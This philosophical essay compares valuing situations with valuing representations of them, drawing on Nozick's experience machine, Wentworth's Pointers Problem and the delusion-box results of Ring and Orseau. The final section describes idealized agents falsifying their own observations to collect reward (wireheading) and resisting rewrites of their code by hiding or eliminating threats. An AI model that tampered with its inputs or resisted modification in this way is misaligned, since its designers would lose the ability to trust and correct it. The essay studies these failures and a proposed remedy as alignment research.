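# Do agents evaluate situations or their representations of situations?

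## The two views and what separates them

Decision theory studies how an agent with certain beliefs and preferences chooses, or ought to choose, among its options. An agent in this sense is anything that selects actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. An agent's preferences are usually described by assigning values to the possible results of its actions. The agent might value situations themselves, meaning the ways things are or could be. Or it might value situations only as it pictures or describes them to itself, in which case describing the same situation differently could change its value.

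We call these the situation view and the representation view. The philosophers and computer scientists whose work bears on the question do not classify themselves this way, and some have written things that fit both views.

### A pond and a camera

Suppose a pond keeper wants fish in the pond but can see it only through a camera. The pond and whatever is in it are the situation. The camera's picture is a representation of the situation, and so is the description the keeper forms from the picture ("there are carp by the inlet"). A representation may be wrong, or it may be partial, as when the camera covers only one corner of the pond. It is also only one of several that would fit the same pond. Evaluation is the step at which the keeper assigns a value or rank, which then guides what the keeper does, such as restocking the pond or leaving it alone.

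On the situation view, the keeper values there being fish in the pond and uses the picture to estimate whether there are any. If a prankster has taped a photograph of carp over the lens, the keeper's high valuation was a bad estimate of the pond's value. On the representation view, the keeper values the pond as represented. The keeper may value the pond more when thinking of it as two-thirds stocked than when thinking of it as a third short, and neither valuation is a correction of the other.

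### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each item in some domain, with higher numbers for items the agent prefers. In the standard set-up, which *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) restates, the items are situations, meaning states of the environment, and each state fixes the value of every property, including the agent's own properties. If w is a situation and U(w) is its utility, an agent that could foresee exactly which w each action leads to would pick the action with the highest U(w).

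The keeper behind the camera cannot do that and has to weigh possibilities. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible situations, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a stocked pond has a utility of 10 for the keeper and an empty one 0, and that restocking guarantees fish but lowers the utility by 2, to 8. The screen shows carp. If the keeper puts the chance that the carp are real at 0.9, leaving the pond alone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is higher than 8. If the keeper puts the chance at 0.7, the expected utility of leaving the pond alone is 7, and restocking is the better choice.

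The order of preference among the three results (fish for free, fish at a cost, no fish) is the same in both calculations, so the keeper could not have decided what to do from the ranking alone. *Values*, a page on a wiki about the theory of agents, illustrates the point with a choice between a sure neutral outcome and a gamble between a good one and a bad one. Multiplying values by probabilities and adding up the products requires a cardinal measure, one in which the distances between numbers carry meaning. In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock adds that the agent must also be able to compute this measure from what it has.

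What the agent has is a representation. Write r for the representation and v(r) for the value that the agent computes from it. If r is "the screen shows carp", then for a keeper who maximises expected utility

v(r) = Σ P(w | r) U(w),

where the sum runs over all the possible situations and P(w | r) is the probability of each, given r. With the keeper's first estimate, v(r) for the pond left alone is 9. Nothing in the notation assumes that every agent computes v in this way, or that v captures everything the agent values. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that it is incomplete to identify an agent's values with the explicit value representations that feed its decisions. Here v is just the number that guides the choice.

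### Complete worlds, partial situations and latent variables

In philosophy, a possible world is a way things might be, specified in every detail. Most of what people say they want is much less specific. Pollock uses "situation token" for a complete specification of a world and "situation-type" for a partial description that many worlds could fit. Goals are situation-types. For example, "the pond has fish" doesn't specify the weather, the keeper's name or the price of feed.

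One way to make partial situations exact is to identify each with the set of complete worlds in which it holds. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats outcomes like this: the outcome of the Eiffel Tower being in Rome is the set of all worlds in which it stands there, however else they differ. Linguists and philosophers of language also work with situations as parts of worlds, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Situations in Natural Language Semantics* they have reached no consensus on what situations are. The sets-of-worlds version will do for the pond. The utility of a partial situation is then the average utility of the worlds in it, weighted by how probable the agent takes each of them to be. (Whether utility belongs in the first place to whole worlds or to events within them is itself a dispute in decision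 theory.)

Agents also need partial descriptions for practical reasons. Pollock works from an estimate of 10^78 elementary particles in the universe. If each could be in only 16 states, which he considers a gross underestimate, the universe would have 16 to the power of 10^78 possible states. Even an agent that reduced the world to 300 yes-or-no variables would face about 10^90 combinations, more than the number of particles. An agent must therefore evaluate only a small part of the world and hope that the rest makes no difference. *Separability*, a book chapter on efficient deliberation, holds that such a narrow evaluation guides decisions well when it ranks the options as an evaluation of their entire worlds would.

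An agent also cannot observe most of what its description contains. A latent variable is a quantity in an agent's model of the world that the agent infers rather than observes. For example, the keeper infers the number of carp from bright and dark patches on a screen. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, points out that nearly everything people care about is latent, including other people, and that no amount of reasoning would make up for the missing data. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. An agent does not have to compute all its latent variables to choose well. It only needs to know how utility changes with the things its actions affect, so it can value the happiness of someone it has never thought about.

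### Input, subject and mistake

Wentworth holds two views about his own values that are hard to reconcile. The first is that their inputs cannot be complete physical states of the world, because people had values long before anyone knew of quantum fields. The second is that he values the actual state of the world, not his estimate of it. Much of the difficulty comes from confusing three questions: what the evaluating process takes as input, what the value is about, and what standard determines whether a choice is a mistake.

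The two views need not disagree much about the inputs to evaluation. Whatever computes a value has to work on something available to it, and a pond is not available to an agent in a hut. Pollock says that agents evaluate "the world as represented" by their beliefs. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* makes the same point about planning, which is a search through a model. In *What's a good ontology?*, Constantin (2015) treats concepts as the inputs. Standing a few yards from a lion activates "tan", "lion" and "danger", and the evaluation combines the values attached to them. A supporter of the situation view can accept all of this, because the view does not require the situation itself to be the input.

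Using a representation to evaluate doesn't settle what is being evaluated, because a process can operate on one thing and be about another. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, supposes that people learn models of their surroundings and then bind structures in those models, such as the one representing their mother, to their motivations. It would be odd to conclude that people love a part of their model. *Ontology identification* gives a more technical case, in which a machine's utility function measures the diamond in its model of the world, although its designers want actual diamond, meaning carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

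An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry helps show how the views differ. If Beryl saw Meryl sprinkle white powder on Cheryl's dinner, and the powder was a deadly poison, then Beryl saw Meryl sprinkle a deadly poison on the dinner, whether or not Beryl knew it. But if Beryl saw *that* Meryl sprinkled the white powder, it need not follow that she saw *that* Meryl sprinkled poison. The first report is about a scene and stays true however the scene is accurately redescribed, while the second depends on how Beryl took the scene. On the situation view, valuing is like seeing a scene; on the representation view, it is like seeing that something is so.

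Caring about appearances is easy to mistake for the representation view, but the two are different. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, which draws a sharp boundary between an agent and its environment, distinguishes utility functions over states of the environment, over observations, over the agent's internal states and over its actions. One keeper might want fish in the pond, another might want fish on the screen, and a third might want only peace of mind. The keeper who wants fish on the screen still values a situation, the state of the screen, and would accept a photograph to tape over the lens. The keeper who wants fish in the pond would refuse it. Both views can explain this refusal, because the keeper considers the offer under the description "an empty pond with a photograph over the lens" and gives that a low value. As Wentworth notes, behaviour is generally a weak guide, because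 it depends only on the agent's estimates and cannot show what the agent would count as an error in them.

The two views also differ over mistakes. Suppose the keeper trusts the screen, does not restock, and later finds the photograph. On both views, the keeper held a false belief. On the situation view, the keeper also got the value wrong, since v(r) was 9 and U(w) was 0. The choice may still have been reasonable given the evidence, but it fell short of a standard set by the actual situation. On the representation view, the valuation was correct for the pond as the keeper then represented it, and the discovery gives the keeper a new representation to value. Mistakes of valuation are still possible on this view, but only internal ones, such as a slip in computing v.

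Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, build the outside standard into their definitions. They score a program by the whole history of the environment it brings about, using a utility function that is external to the agent and that the agent need not represent. This makes clear what it means for an agent to do badly without knowing it, but the standard is the designer's, and a person has no designer to consult. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, relies on a similar distinction when he warns that optimising for options that look good to people is different from optimising for options that are good. His warning makes sense only if whether an option is good depends on something beyond how it looks to people.

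Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to what a person values. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be content merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, no state of the world can match that belief, and Wentworth concludes that talk of such a value being "actually satisfied" confuses categories. So besides distinguishing what an evaluation takes as input from what it is about, the situation view needs an account of which parts of a representation correspond to anything. A commenter on *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought* raises a related doubt about the values themselves. The commenter points out that to speak of learning about something implies a fact that one's beliefs approach, and doubts that human desires converge on any such fact. For example, someone who keeps carp and loses interest in them may have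 discovered an error about their values, or their values may just have changed.

### Representation-invariance

The disagreement about redescription is over whether v is representation-invariant. Here, two representations describe the same situation when they are true in exactly the same worlds, and v is representation-invariant if v(r) = v(r′) whenever r and r′ describe the same situation. Representations that are true in different worlds can still receive different values. "The pond has fish" and "the pond is two metres deep" may both be true of one pond, but each is true in some worlds where the other is false, and nobody would expect them to receive the same value.

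An agent's values for representations, v, yield a function on situations exactly when v is invariant, meaning that it assigns the same value to any two representations of the same situation. If v is invariant, we can define U(w) = v(r) for each situation w that has a representation, where r is any representation of w, because every choice of r gives the same number. Conversely, if a function U satisfies U(w) = v(r) for every r that describes w, then any two representations of w have the value U(w), so v is invariant.

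Now take a pond that the keeper stocked with 100 carp, of which 40 are alive, and a keeper who counts survivors as gains and deaths as losses:

v("40 of the 100 carp are alive") = 40  
v("60 of the 100 carp are dead") = −60

The two sentences are true in the same worlds, and no single number can serve as U(w). Psychologists call effects of this sort framing.

A keeper who computes expected utility by the formula above cannot end up here. The representation enters the formula only through the probabilities P(w | r), which are the same for any two descriptions true in the same worlds, provided the keeper learns nothing further from the choice of words. Real agents can depart from the formula in at least two ways. One is by failing to notice that two descriptions are equivalent. This is a familiar difficulty in the theory of belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, identifying a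 proposition with a set of worlds seems to imply, wrongly, that anyone who believes one proposition believes every other that is true in the same worlds.

Agents may also not be averaging over worlds at all. In *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), Loui proposes that an agent can have reasons for valuing a state that are based on an incomplete list of its properties, and that these reasons need not be related to the probabilities of the unlisted properties. Such an agent has a v that it did not compute from any U. Its values may be invariant, but the method doesn't guarantee it. On the situation view, a failure of invariance always means that something has gone wrong, but on the representation view it may only mean that the agent represents the pond in two ways.

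Passing the test proves less than failing it does. The keeper who wants carp on the screen can pass by giving every description of the same picture the same value, without caring whether there is a fish in the water.

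## The experience machine and the unseen atrocity: preferring what one will never observe

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a customer's brain to produce any experience the customer likes, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while the customer floats in a tank with electrodes on the brain. Customers choose two years of experiences from a library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While inside, they don't know they are in a tank. Anyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to look after others. Nozick asks whether one should plug in for life, and he thinks that people would not.

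Nozick's 1989 version removes some distractions. The choice now covers the rest of the customer's life, without breaks, and the customer forgets having made it. Nozick sets aside whether people can know they aren't already in such a machine, and whether the experiences in it would themselves be a real world. He asks only whether how a life feels is all that matters about it, so that life in the machine would be the best life or tie for best.

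### What refusing the machine would show

The argument has four steps:

1. A life in the machine can feel just like a life outside it, or better.
2. Someone who cared only about how life feels would be indifferent if the two lives felt the same, and would plug in if the machine felt better.
3. Most people would not plug in, even if the machine felt better.
4. So most people care about something besides how life feels.

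Philosophers have mainly used the experience machine against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument applies equally to any theory on which only mental states count. On such a theory, winning a Nobel Prize can be good for the winner, but only because of the pleasure or other mental states that follow.

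The argument has a gap as a refutation of hedonism, because most people could care about something that does not make their lives better. The encyclopedia therefore recommends reading it as an inference to the best explanation, in which so many people care about contact with reality because it really is valuable. That inference is unnecessary here, because the question is what people value, not what they should value, and the fourth line already covers what they value.

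Nozick gives three reasons for refusing. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. They also want contact with something deeper than a world made by people. He then imagines improved machines to meet such objections. A transformation machine turns customers into the people they would like to be, and a result machine produces in the world any result they would have produced. He suspects these would not be enough either, because people may want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

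Nozick's most useful example for this question does not involve the machine. Few parents would want their children to have a happy life that depended on deceptions the children never detected, in which critics only pretended to admire their work, their partners were secretly unfaithful and their own children detested them. Nozick says that the deceived person's pleasure comes from thinking he is loved, but that he wants to actually be loved. In the notation used for the pond, v(r) is high and U(w) is low. If Nozick is right, someone who gave this person the belief without the love would not have given him what he wanted.

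Nozick also holds that connection to reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, and that people desire it because it is important. The situation view does not need this claim, because it is about what agents value, not whether they are right to value it.

### Starting inside the machine

The third step is an empirical claim, and people might refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to reality. One is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People who imagine Nozick's machine start outside it, so refusing means changing nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kolber suggested in 1994 reversing the story, so that people imagine they are already in a machine and decide whether to leave.

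De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked undergraduates whether they would leave a simulated life. In the story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to the student's door one Saturday morning, explains that there has been a mistake and that the student's whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether the student would like to unplug. Each of three versions went to 24 students, according to *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides by Weijers (2018). When the students were told nothing about the life outside, 54 per cent chose to return to it. The figure was 13 per cent when that life was a prisoner's in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when it was a multimillionaire artist's in Monaco.

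(The encyclopedia gives 13 per cent as the result of the reversal without mentioning the prison, which makes the drop look far more dramatic than it was.)

De Brigard concludes that people prefer the life they are used to, virtual or not, and that their refusal to enter Nozick's machine is not evidence that they value contact with reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that risk aversion may also cause the refusal, and points to users of Second Life, an online virtual environment, who find meaning in simulated experiences.

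The Monaco version is his best evidence. Half of the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious, so something other than a taste for luxury or reality made them stay. The version with no description helps him less. If attachment to the status quo explained everything, nearly all the students should have stayed, but 13 of the 24 (54 per cent) left. Some of them may have hoped for a better life outside. The sample is also very small, so the result is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35 to 72 per cent.

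Reversing the story reverses the status quo bias instead of removing it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the machine is now the status quo, so the bias favours staying in. Students who leave would also lose everyone they know. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, reports an experiment by Smith which suggests that this loss made the bias in De Brigard's results look larger than it was. Reluctance to leave one's friends isn't obviously a bias, even if the friends are part of a program.

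### Advice for Boris

Weijers tried to design a story that favours neither side. He gave each student in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing, one of seven versions of the experience machine. Of the 79 students who got Nozick's original story, 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. About a third of them gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a worry that the machine would break down.

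In the version meant to be fairest, the students advise a stranger named Boris. He has just found out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, switching between them without noticing. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will forget having chosen. About 45 per cent of the 77 students who read this version thought Boris should choose reality. Weijers concludes that the case gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states count.

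Status quo bias accounts for only part of the fall from 84 to 45 per cent, because Boris's story differs from Nozick's in several ways at once. In the 2018 slides, Weijers divides a 40-point gap, apparently from an earlier round of the research, into 16 points for removing irrelevant details, 12 for choosing for a stranger and 12 for evening out the status quo. In the later round, evening out the status quo seems to have made a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.457, against a usual threshold of 0.05). Choosing for a stranger also does more than reduce bias, since a person might want to live in contact with reality and still hesitate to recommend it to Boris if it meant giving up his happiness.

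Rowland objects that someone can value both pleasure and reality, yet give pleasure enough weight to prefer a much happier life in the machine. De Brigard's prison and Monaco results fit this well, since many more students would leave the machine for a pleasant reality than for a miserable one. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine and in reality, and gave it to 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Of these, 73 said that Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

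The encyclopedia's entry dismisses the study because Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. This is a fair complaint about the design, but Rowland anticipated it by asking people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. If many had been indifferent, they should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

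A second difficulty affects any comparison of lives that feel the same, including one by Lin that *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) discusses. Nobody can be completely certain that only pleasure matters, so even someone who is almost certain should choose reality, just in case, if they can do so without losing any pleasure. The 73 answers therefore can't show how much people care about reality. They do show that people assign different values to lives that feel the same, which is the issue here, and even those who choose reality just in case are doing this.

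Other people may be a large part of what the refusers want. In a survey described in the 2018 slides, 58 per cent of 140 people would have stayed out of a machine. Only 32 per cent of 101 people would have stayed out in a second version, where all their family and friends were already permanently out of reach in machines of their own. Weijers infers that reality isn't worth much to people without their families. The result is hard to use here, because life outside would also feel lonelier in the second version, which would give even a person who cared only about experiences a reason to change their answer.

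A study by Hindriks and Douven, summarised in the encyclopedia, comes closer to separating the two. They replaced the machine with a pill that gives the pleasure without changing how the user perceives the world, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. This is what one would expect if many of them objected more to losing touch with the world than to artificial pleasure, though people may simply find a pill less strange than a tank.

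Status quo bias seriously weakens the case against hedonism, which relied on nearly everyone refusing the machine. It does much less to weaken the claim that people can value what they will never observe. The students who told Boris to choose reality knew that he would enjoy it less and would never be able to tell the difference, so the claim is true if even some of them were sincere.

### Ranking worlds from pictures

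In Nozick's story, the person choosing knows how the two lives differ, and only the person inside the machine is unaware of the difference. Wentworth opens *The Pointers Problem* with a case in which the person choosing is unaware of it too. To find out what he wants, an AI system asks him to rank possible worlds based on snapshots of them. He cannot examine entire worlds, so he has to rely on pictures, videos and descriptions. In one of two worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Unless the system already considers the genocide important enough to point out, he probably won't notice it and will rank the two worlds about equally, although he would prefer the one without it.

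Suppose a world without a genocide is worth 100 to the viewer and a world with one is worth 0. The viewer puts the chance of a genocide at 1 per cent if the pictures look harmless, and at 95 per cent if they show mass graves on the news. In world A, somebody has prevented the genocide, but the trains run slightly slower as a result. The slower trains show up in the pictures and reduce the world's value by 1.

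| World | What the pictures show | Viewer's estimate | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: genocide prevented | Slower trains | 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98 | 99 |
| B: genocide hidden | Nothing unusual | 0.99 × 100 = 99 | 0 |
| C: genocide in the news | Mass graves | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0 |

The viewer reasons well and answers every question honestly, but still ranks B first, although A is by far the best of the three. A system that learns from these rankings will conclude that the viewer dislikes seeing pictures of mass graves but does not mind the genocide itself. If it acts on this, it will let the genocide happen and keep it out of the news.

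Wentworth considers asking the viewer to rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures of the results, but thinks this would work only for an ideal reasoner with an accurate model of the world, unlimited computing power and a clear idea of where each action fits into the model. People cannot work out all the effects of an action, their models may be wrong, and they may lack the concepts to understand what the system proposes. Someone from before modern science, for example, could not have ranked a proposal for genetic engineering.

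As Wentworth acknowledges, the viewer's ranking can be a mistake only if the worlds have a "real" utility for the viewer, from which the viewer's estimate can diverge. The case therefore cannot prove the situation view to someone who doubts that such a utility exists. It does show that without this view, the viewer would have no grounds for objecting to world B as long as the news did not report what was happening there.

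### Values stated in the terms of a model

To say what the real utility could be, Wentworth describes a textbook agent as a stand-in for a person. The agent has a causal model, a network of variables in which some influence others. Call the variables X. Most of them are latent. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[U(X) | do(a)],

where E is the expected value according to the agent's model, and do(a) means that the agent performs a and the effects spread through the network. The rule resembles the formula for v(r) in the pond example. There, however, U took complete situations. Here it takes variables that belong to the agent's own model, such as "number of carp" or "whether my friend is happy".

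Wentworth distinguishes U(X) from its expectation, which is the agent's estimate of U(X). He can therefore say that people care about how things are, not about their estimates. But he also holds that U is well-defined only within the agent's model, so the standard for judging the estimate is itself stated in the agent's terms. He describes three ways the variables can be out of reach.

The agent may never estimate some of them. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth explains how an agent can nevertheless value them, using a utility function that is a sum of separate terms, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) and so on. If two actions a and b differ only in their effect on X₃, the other terms are the same for both and cancel out:

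E[U | do(a)] − E[U | do(b)] = E[f₃(X₃) | do(a)] − E[f₃(X₃) | do(b)].

The agent can choose correctly by thinking about X₃ alone. If X₁ is the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai whom the agent's actions will not affect, it counts in the agent's utility even though the agent never computes it. It also doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, so an observer could not infer from the agent's choices whether, or how much, the stranger's happiness matters to the agent.

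An agent may also be unable to learn the value of a variable, however much evidence it gathers. Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch his name on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. He would care a good deal whether the name was really on it, but if someone removed the plaque at the last minute, he might never know. He therefore prefers one of two launches that would look identical to him for the rest of his life. He says the mathematics of expected utility doesn't require agents to ever learn their utility, though people tend to think they will. The spacecraft is a simpler case than the experience machine because there is no bliss to weigh against the truth.

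The third possibility is that nothing in the world corresponds to the variable. Ghosts were the earlier example, and Wentworth adds perpetual motion machines. He does not think that all concepts are like this. "Tree" picks out a recurring pattern, so an observer who examines one tree learns something about the next. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern, because recognising it helps with prediction.

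The first two possibilities don't threaten the situation view, because whether a stranger in Mumbai is happy and whether a name is on the plaque don't depend on anyone's estimate. With ghosts, there is nothing for the estimate to be about. Valuing the happiness of ghosts can still guide a person's choices, for instance by leading them to avoid building on a graveyard, but only the representation guides them. A supporter of the situation view could reply that the person values the existence of happy ghosts, and that no actual situation contains any. This reply works if the person's idea of a ghost is clear enough to determine which possible worlds contain one, but it works less well if the idea makes sense only as part of a mistaken picture of how the world works.

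Wentworth took the name of the problem from Demski, who warned about options that merely look good. Demski also argues that a system acting on a person's behalf should adopt the person's prior (the probabilities the person starts from, before any evidence) as well as the person's utility function. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed *The Pointers Problem*, agrees, because she thinks using such a system should be rational from the user's own point of view. This creates a tension for anyone trying to act on Demski's warning, because the system should aim at what is actually good rather than what looks good to the user, but it has to judge what is actually good from the user's starting beliefs.

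Kosoy draws a puzzle from this. If the user already acts almost optimally given those beliefs, a system that starts from the same beliefs seems unable to do better. She answers that the system can observe and do things the user cannot. In the pond example, a helper who shared the keeper's values and initial beliefs but also had a net would soon find out about the photograph. The keeper would have every reason to accept the helper's verdict, because the helper has better estimated what the keeper was trying to estimate.

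Kosoy judges the question "important, but not that novel". Demski had written about it before, and she finds it very similar to a problem that de Blanc described for a single agent that changes its model of the world, except that here the values must pass from a user's model to a machine's. She thinks causal networks may be a better approach, but that the post does little to show this. Her main criticism is that Wentworth treats the agent's model as fixed. People learn, so it is better to think of them as starting with many hypotheses about the world, and their utility function has to make sense under each of them. This makes it less strange that people's values refer to a model that is partly wrong, since they never relied on a single model. Wentworth sees a different merit in the post, saying in his own review that it turns a vague problem into one that can be stated mathematically.

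### Whether the verdicts are about descriptions

A supporter of the representation view could accept every verdict so far. People who refuse the experience machine have compared two descriptions, "a happy life in a tank" and "a life outside it", rather than two lives they have lived. Similarly, Wentworth's readers prefer the world without the genocide because he has told them about it. If he had shown them only the pictures, they would have had no preference. In each case the person choosing represents the two options differently, so on the representation view the options can differ in value.

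The reply is correct that every verdict on an imagined case must come from a representation of it. But if this showed that people value the representation rather than the situation, a parallel argument would show that people only ever have beliefs about representations. Someone may believe, from photographs and reports, that there are bodies under a field. The belief is still about the field, and digging will show whether it is true.

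The viewer's later judgment of the first ranking is better evidence. Suppose the viewer ranks B above A and then learns about the genocide. As with the keeper who trusted the screen, the first ranking was wrong only on the situation view. Most people in the viewer's position would surely say they had been wrong. Nozick's deceived man, on finding out, is also unlikely to think that his marriage was good until then.

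Such regret isn't conclusive, because it comes after the representation has changed. The viewer might only be giving a low value to a new representation, of having overlooked a genocide. But the viewer can also commit in advance, by telling the system to ignore any ranking that depends on pictures and to search for the graves itself, even in worlds where the viewer would never hear of them. A supporter of the representation view can reply that the viewer now values the description "a world with no genocide, whether or not I ever find out". But whether that description is true depends on the graves, not on anything the viewer will come to think. If the viewer values the description because of what would make it true, it is hard to see how the viewer values the description and not the absence of genocide.

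A person might care about genocides that nobody ever hears of and still value the same world differently under two accurate descriptions. In the experiments, people's choice between reality and the machine changes with the story. Löhr found that philosophers also answered different versions inconsistently and did only slightly better than other people, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But most of these stories describe different situations, so someone whose values were perfectly representation-invariant could answer each version differently. For example, a person who is already in a machine is not in the same position as a person outside one, and Boris's life is not the student's own. To detect a failure of invariance, an experimenter would have to keep all the facts the same and change only the words.

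## The delusion box: agents that can falsify their own inputs

It is hard to tell what people value from their answers about the experience machine, because the answers depend on so many details of the story. A mathematically defined agent is easier to study. Its utility function is part of its definition, so a theorist can give the agent a way to produce its own experiences and work out whether the agent would use it. Ring and Orseau (2011) did this for four kinds of agent in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* and concluded that three would use it.

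### Choosing one's own observations

Ring and Orseau base their agents on AIXI, an idealized learning agent that no real computer could run. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. Its history, h, is the record of all its actions and observations so far. The agent starts with a prior probability for every computer program that might be generating the observations, and drops those that conflict with its history. A utility function u assigns a number to each history. To choose an action, the agent adds up the utilities of the histories that might follow, weighting each by its probability and by how far ahead it lies.

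A delusion box is any mechanism that lets the agent alter its observations before it receives them. One part of each action acts on the "inner environment", the world in the ordinary sense. The other part is a program, d, which the box applies to the inner environment's output, o, so that the agent receives d(o). At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but an agent that watches a pond through a camera could program the box to show carp whatever is in front of the lens.

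Whether the agent uses the box depends on its utility function. A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability, according to the agent, that it has a working box, and let m be the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Using the box is then worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most pm + (1 − p), because a world without a box could not pay more than 1 per step. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

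p > 1 / (2 − m).

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.8, the agent needs to be about 83 per cent sure that the box works. If the average is 0.5, it needs to be about 67 per cent sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be this sure.

A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once only, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that utility. Suppose the box would take 3 steps to produce the right observations and the actual work would take 10. The agent will then try the box as soon as p, the probability it assigns to the box working, exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to show something easy to predict.

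The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and so looks for observations it did not expect. Because the agent wrote the box's program, it can't learn anything about the world beyond the box from the output. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent would not use the box consistently. They present most of these results as arguments rather than proofs, and the result for the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an ideal version that already knows its true environment. They expect an agent that has to learn its environment to behave similarly.

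In their view, the three agents that use the box are interested "only in some inner value" and not in the environment. Like the keeper who wants fish on the screen, these agents still value a situation, namely the stream of observations they receive, although the description sounds like the representation view. They are not fooled either, since they know the box is on and it gives them exactly what their utility functions reward. If anyone has made a mistake, it is a designer who wanted fish in the pond and used pictures of fish as a stand-in.

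Agents like these may still put a lot of effort into the world outside the box. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In one simple case, the environment can replace the reinforcement-learning agent only with a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output zero. The original agent gets full reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so the best agent of this kind behaves just like one whose only aim is to survive. Similarly, a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then turn on the box. Someone watching it negotiate could easily think it cared about what happened in the world.

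This behaviour is usually called wireheading, after an experiment published by Olds and Milner in 1954, in which rats could press a bar to send a current through a wire into the reward centre of their brains. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers the delusion box a precise analogy to wireheading for agents that receive rewards, and a natural extension of the idea to agents that don't. According to the wiki page *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before the delusion box was proposed that AIXI would find ways to control the channel that delivers its rewards.

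### Scoring a model instead of an observation

Hibbard's way of avoiding wireheading, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from an example about his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them he believes they are resting. He judges that they are reasonably happy. Since he isn't observing them, he must be basing this judgment on his mental model, which he built from earlier observations. He also sometimes watches films, which delude his senses, but they don't change his model of the real world because he knows they are make-believe.

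He turns this into a definition with two steps. First, the agent infers a model of its environment from its history. The model is a program, q, that can include random events, and the agent picks the q that maximises

P(h | q) ρ(q).

P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. For example, if q gives the camera a 0.8 probability of showing fish at each step, independently of other steps, then the probability of "fish, no fish, fish" is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The other factor, ρ(q), is the program's prior probability. It halves with each additional unit of program length, so the agent prefers short explanations.

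In the second step, the agent scores what the model says is going on. Let z be a possible history of the model's internal states, including states that the agent never observes. The utility of the agent's own history is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over all the possible z. This has the same form as v(r) = Σ P(w | r) U(w), the formula for the keeper who maximises expected utility. The history h is the representation, and the model's states take the place of the possible worlds.

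Because h includes the agent's actions as well as its observations, an agent that has turned on a delusion box has a record of doing so, and can use its model to attribute the carp on the screen to the box. If u(h) could depend only on the observations, the agent could not take this into account.

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned a model, and so before anyone knows what the model's states will represent. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", that the agent later matches to something in its model. Until it finds a match, the agent uses a temporary utility function that makes it learn about its environment. If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent fails or keeps looking. The designer therefore needs to know something about the environment, and Hibbard does not claim that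 the method would work in every environment.

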